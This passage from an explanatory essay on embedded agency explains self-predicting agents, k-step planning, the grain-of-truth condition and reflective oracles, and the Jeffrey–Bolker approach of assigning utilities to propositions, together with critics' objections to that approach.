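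The agent's cooperation doesn't cause the other player to cooperate, so this is action-evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it allows cooperation and partly because today's AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities. It probably also has the drawbacks of evidential decision theory, such as leading an agent to refuse to pet a harmless kitten.

They consider several ways for the agent to choose. It can ignore its self-model and use the environment model to plan over the whole future, which they call the embedded best response. A one-step planner instead takes the action with the highest value of

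Q(h,a) = E[(1 − γ)r + γV(h,a,e)].

Here r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the discounted total the agent expects if it then behaves as its self-model predicts. The factor 1 − γ only keeps totals between 0 and 1. The planner maximises over its current action and forecasts all the later ones. Omar needed this kind of forecast to quit as soon as he became a trainee. A k-step planner maximises over the next k actions and forecasts the rest.

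A one-step planner can still plan far ahead, because its self-model learns from the choices it makes. Once the self-model predicts choices made with k steps of planning, planning another k steps on top of it amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about ρ, these planners converge to optimal planning over the infinite future.

Their convergence results assume what they call a grain of truth, that the agent gives some positive weight to the universe it is really in. Its predictions, including those about itself, then almost surely converge to the true probabilities. This condition is demanding because the real universe contains the agent. Changing the agent's initial weights may change its behaviour, and so change the universe that those weights have to cover.

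Wyeth and Hutter's self-predicting version of AIXI doesn't meet the condition, because the agent's model can't represent how the agent chooses. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI if its beliefs cover its own policy, but left open whether they do. Meulemans and colleagues showed that reflective oracles can provide the grain of truth for Self-AIXI and for their own agents. They also proved that a different predictor exists that can reason about universes whose agents use it.

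In infinitely repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, agents that use the embedded best response and have a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what happens.

The agent's estimates don't have to be correct about what doesn't happen. To avoid dividing by zero, the theorem assumes that the agent gives every history a positive probability, and including one completely random universe among those it considers is enough to ensure this. But as in the cosmic-ray example, the agent's estimate for an action it never takes may depend on universes it has little reason to believe in.

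If an action's probability falls to zero in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues define its consequences using a sequence of beliefs that approaches the limit. The best action can depend on which sequence is used. Suppose a player becomes certain that both players will cooperate. If the only other possibility in the earlier beliefs was that both would defect, then defecting is worth 1, and cooperating is better. If the only other possibility was that the player would defect alone, then defecting is worth 3 and is better, even though the player ends up certain of the same thing.

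They also define an equilibrium in which all the agents use the same probabilities to evaluate actions they don't take. These probabilities have to come from outside the agents, for example from a designer or from known facts about how alike the agents are.

### Utilities for propositions

Agents in these models usually assign utilities to complete states or histories. An embedded agent is smaller than the world, so it can't represent a complete world state. Its idea of what such a state contains will also change as it learns more physics. If its utility function applied only to arrangements of particles, it might not know what to value after discovering that particles weren't fundamental.

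This is one reason to assign utilities to propositions instead, as in a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. A proposition can be as incomplete as "Nora's tooth is well on Thursday". Its desirability acts like an expected utility given that the proposition is true, but we don't have to calculate it from the utilities of complete states. The main rule is that if propositions A and B can't both be true, then

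V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

If Nora thinks she is equally likely to be well on Thursday, which is worth 10, or aching, which is worth 4, then the proposition "well or aching" is worth 7. Actions are propositions too, so "I take the 10" can have a desirability without any boundary between the agent and the world. But this doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, conditioning on that proposition still means dividing by zero.

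Supporters also want to allow preferences that no program could evaluate from a complete history. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to histories in which a button is pressed at some time and 0 to histories in which it never is. However long the button has gone unpressed, someone may still press it later, so no finite part of the history can establish that the value is 0. But the agent may be able to compute the probability of a press, which is all it needs to compare actions.

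Critics reply that this works only for convenient beliefs. Suppose a machine runs a randomly chosen program and presses a button if the program ever stops. We can compute the probability that the machine presses the button by any given date, but no program can compute the probability that it ever does. Preferences like this can also leave an agent without a best policy, as in Hordijk and Tijms's stopping problem. Supporters would accept a policy whose loss stays within some limit.

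Critics also doubt that new physics is a reason to give up ordinary utility functions. An agent could define its utility over the things it cares about, such as teeth and people, and treat physics as a more detailed account of how they behave. Supporters answer that people don't stick to one way of describing the world, and that reconciling what they value under different descriptions may take endless philosophical work. Critics think this difficulty comes from people's preferences, which are only partly coherent and change over time. They add that the propositional framework is incomplete, because an agent would also need a language for its propositions and a rule for revising their desirabilities after each observation.
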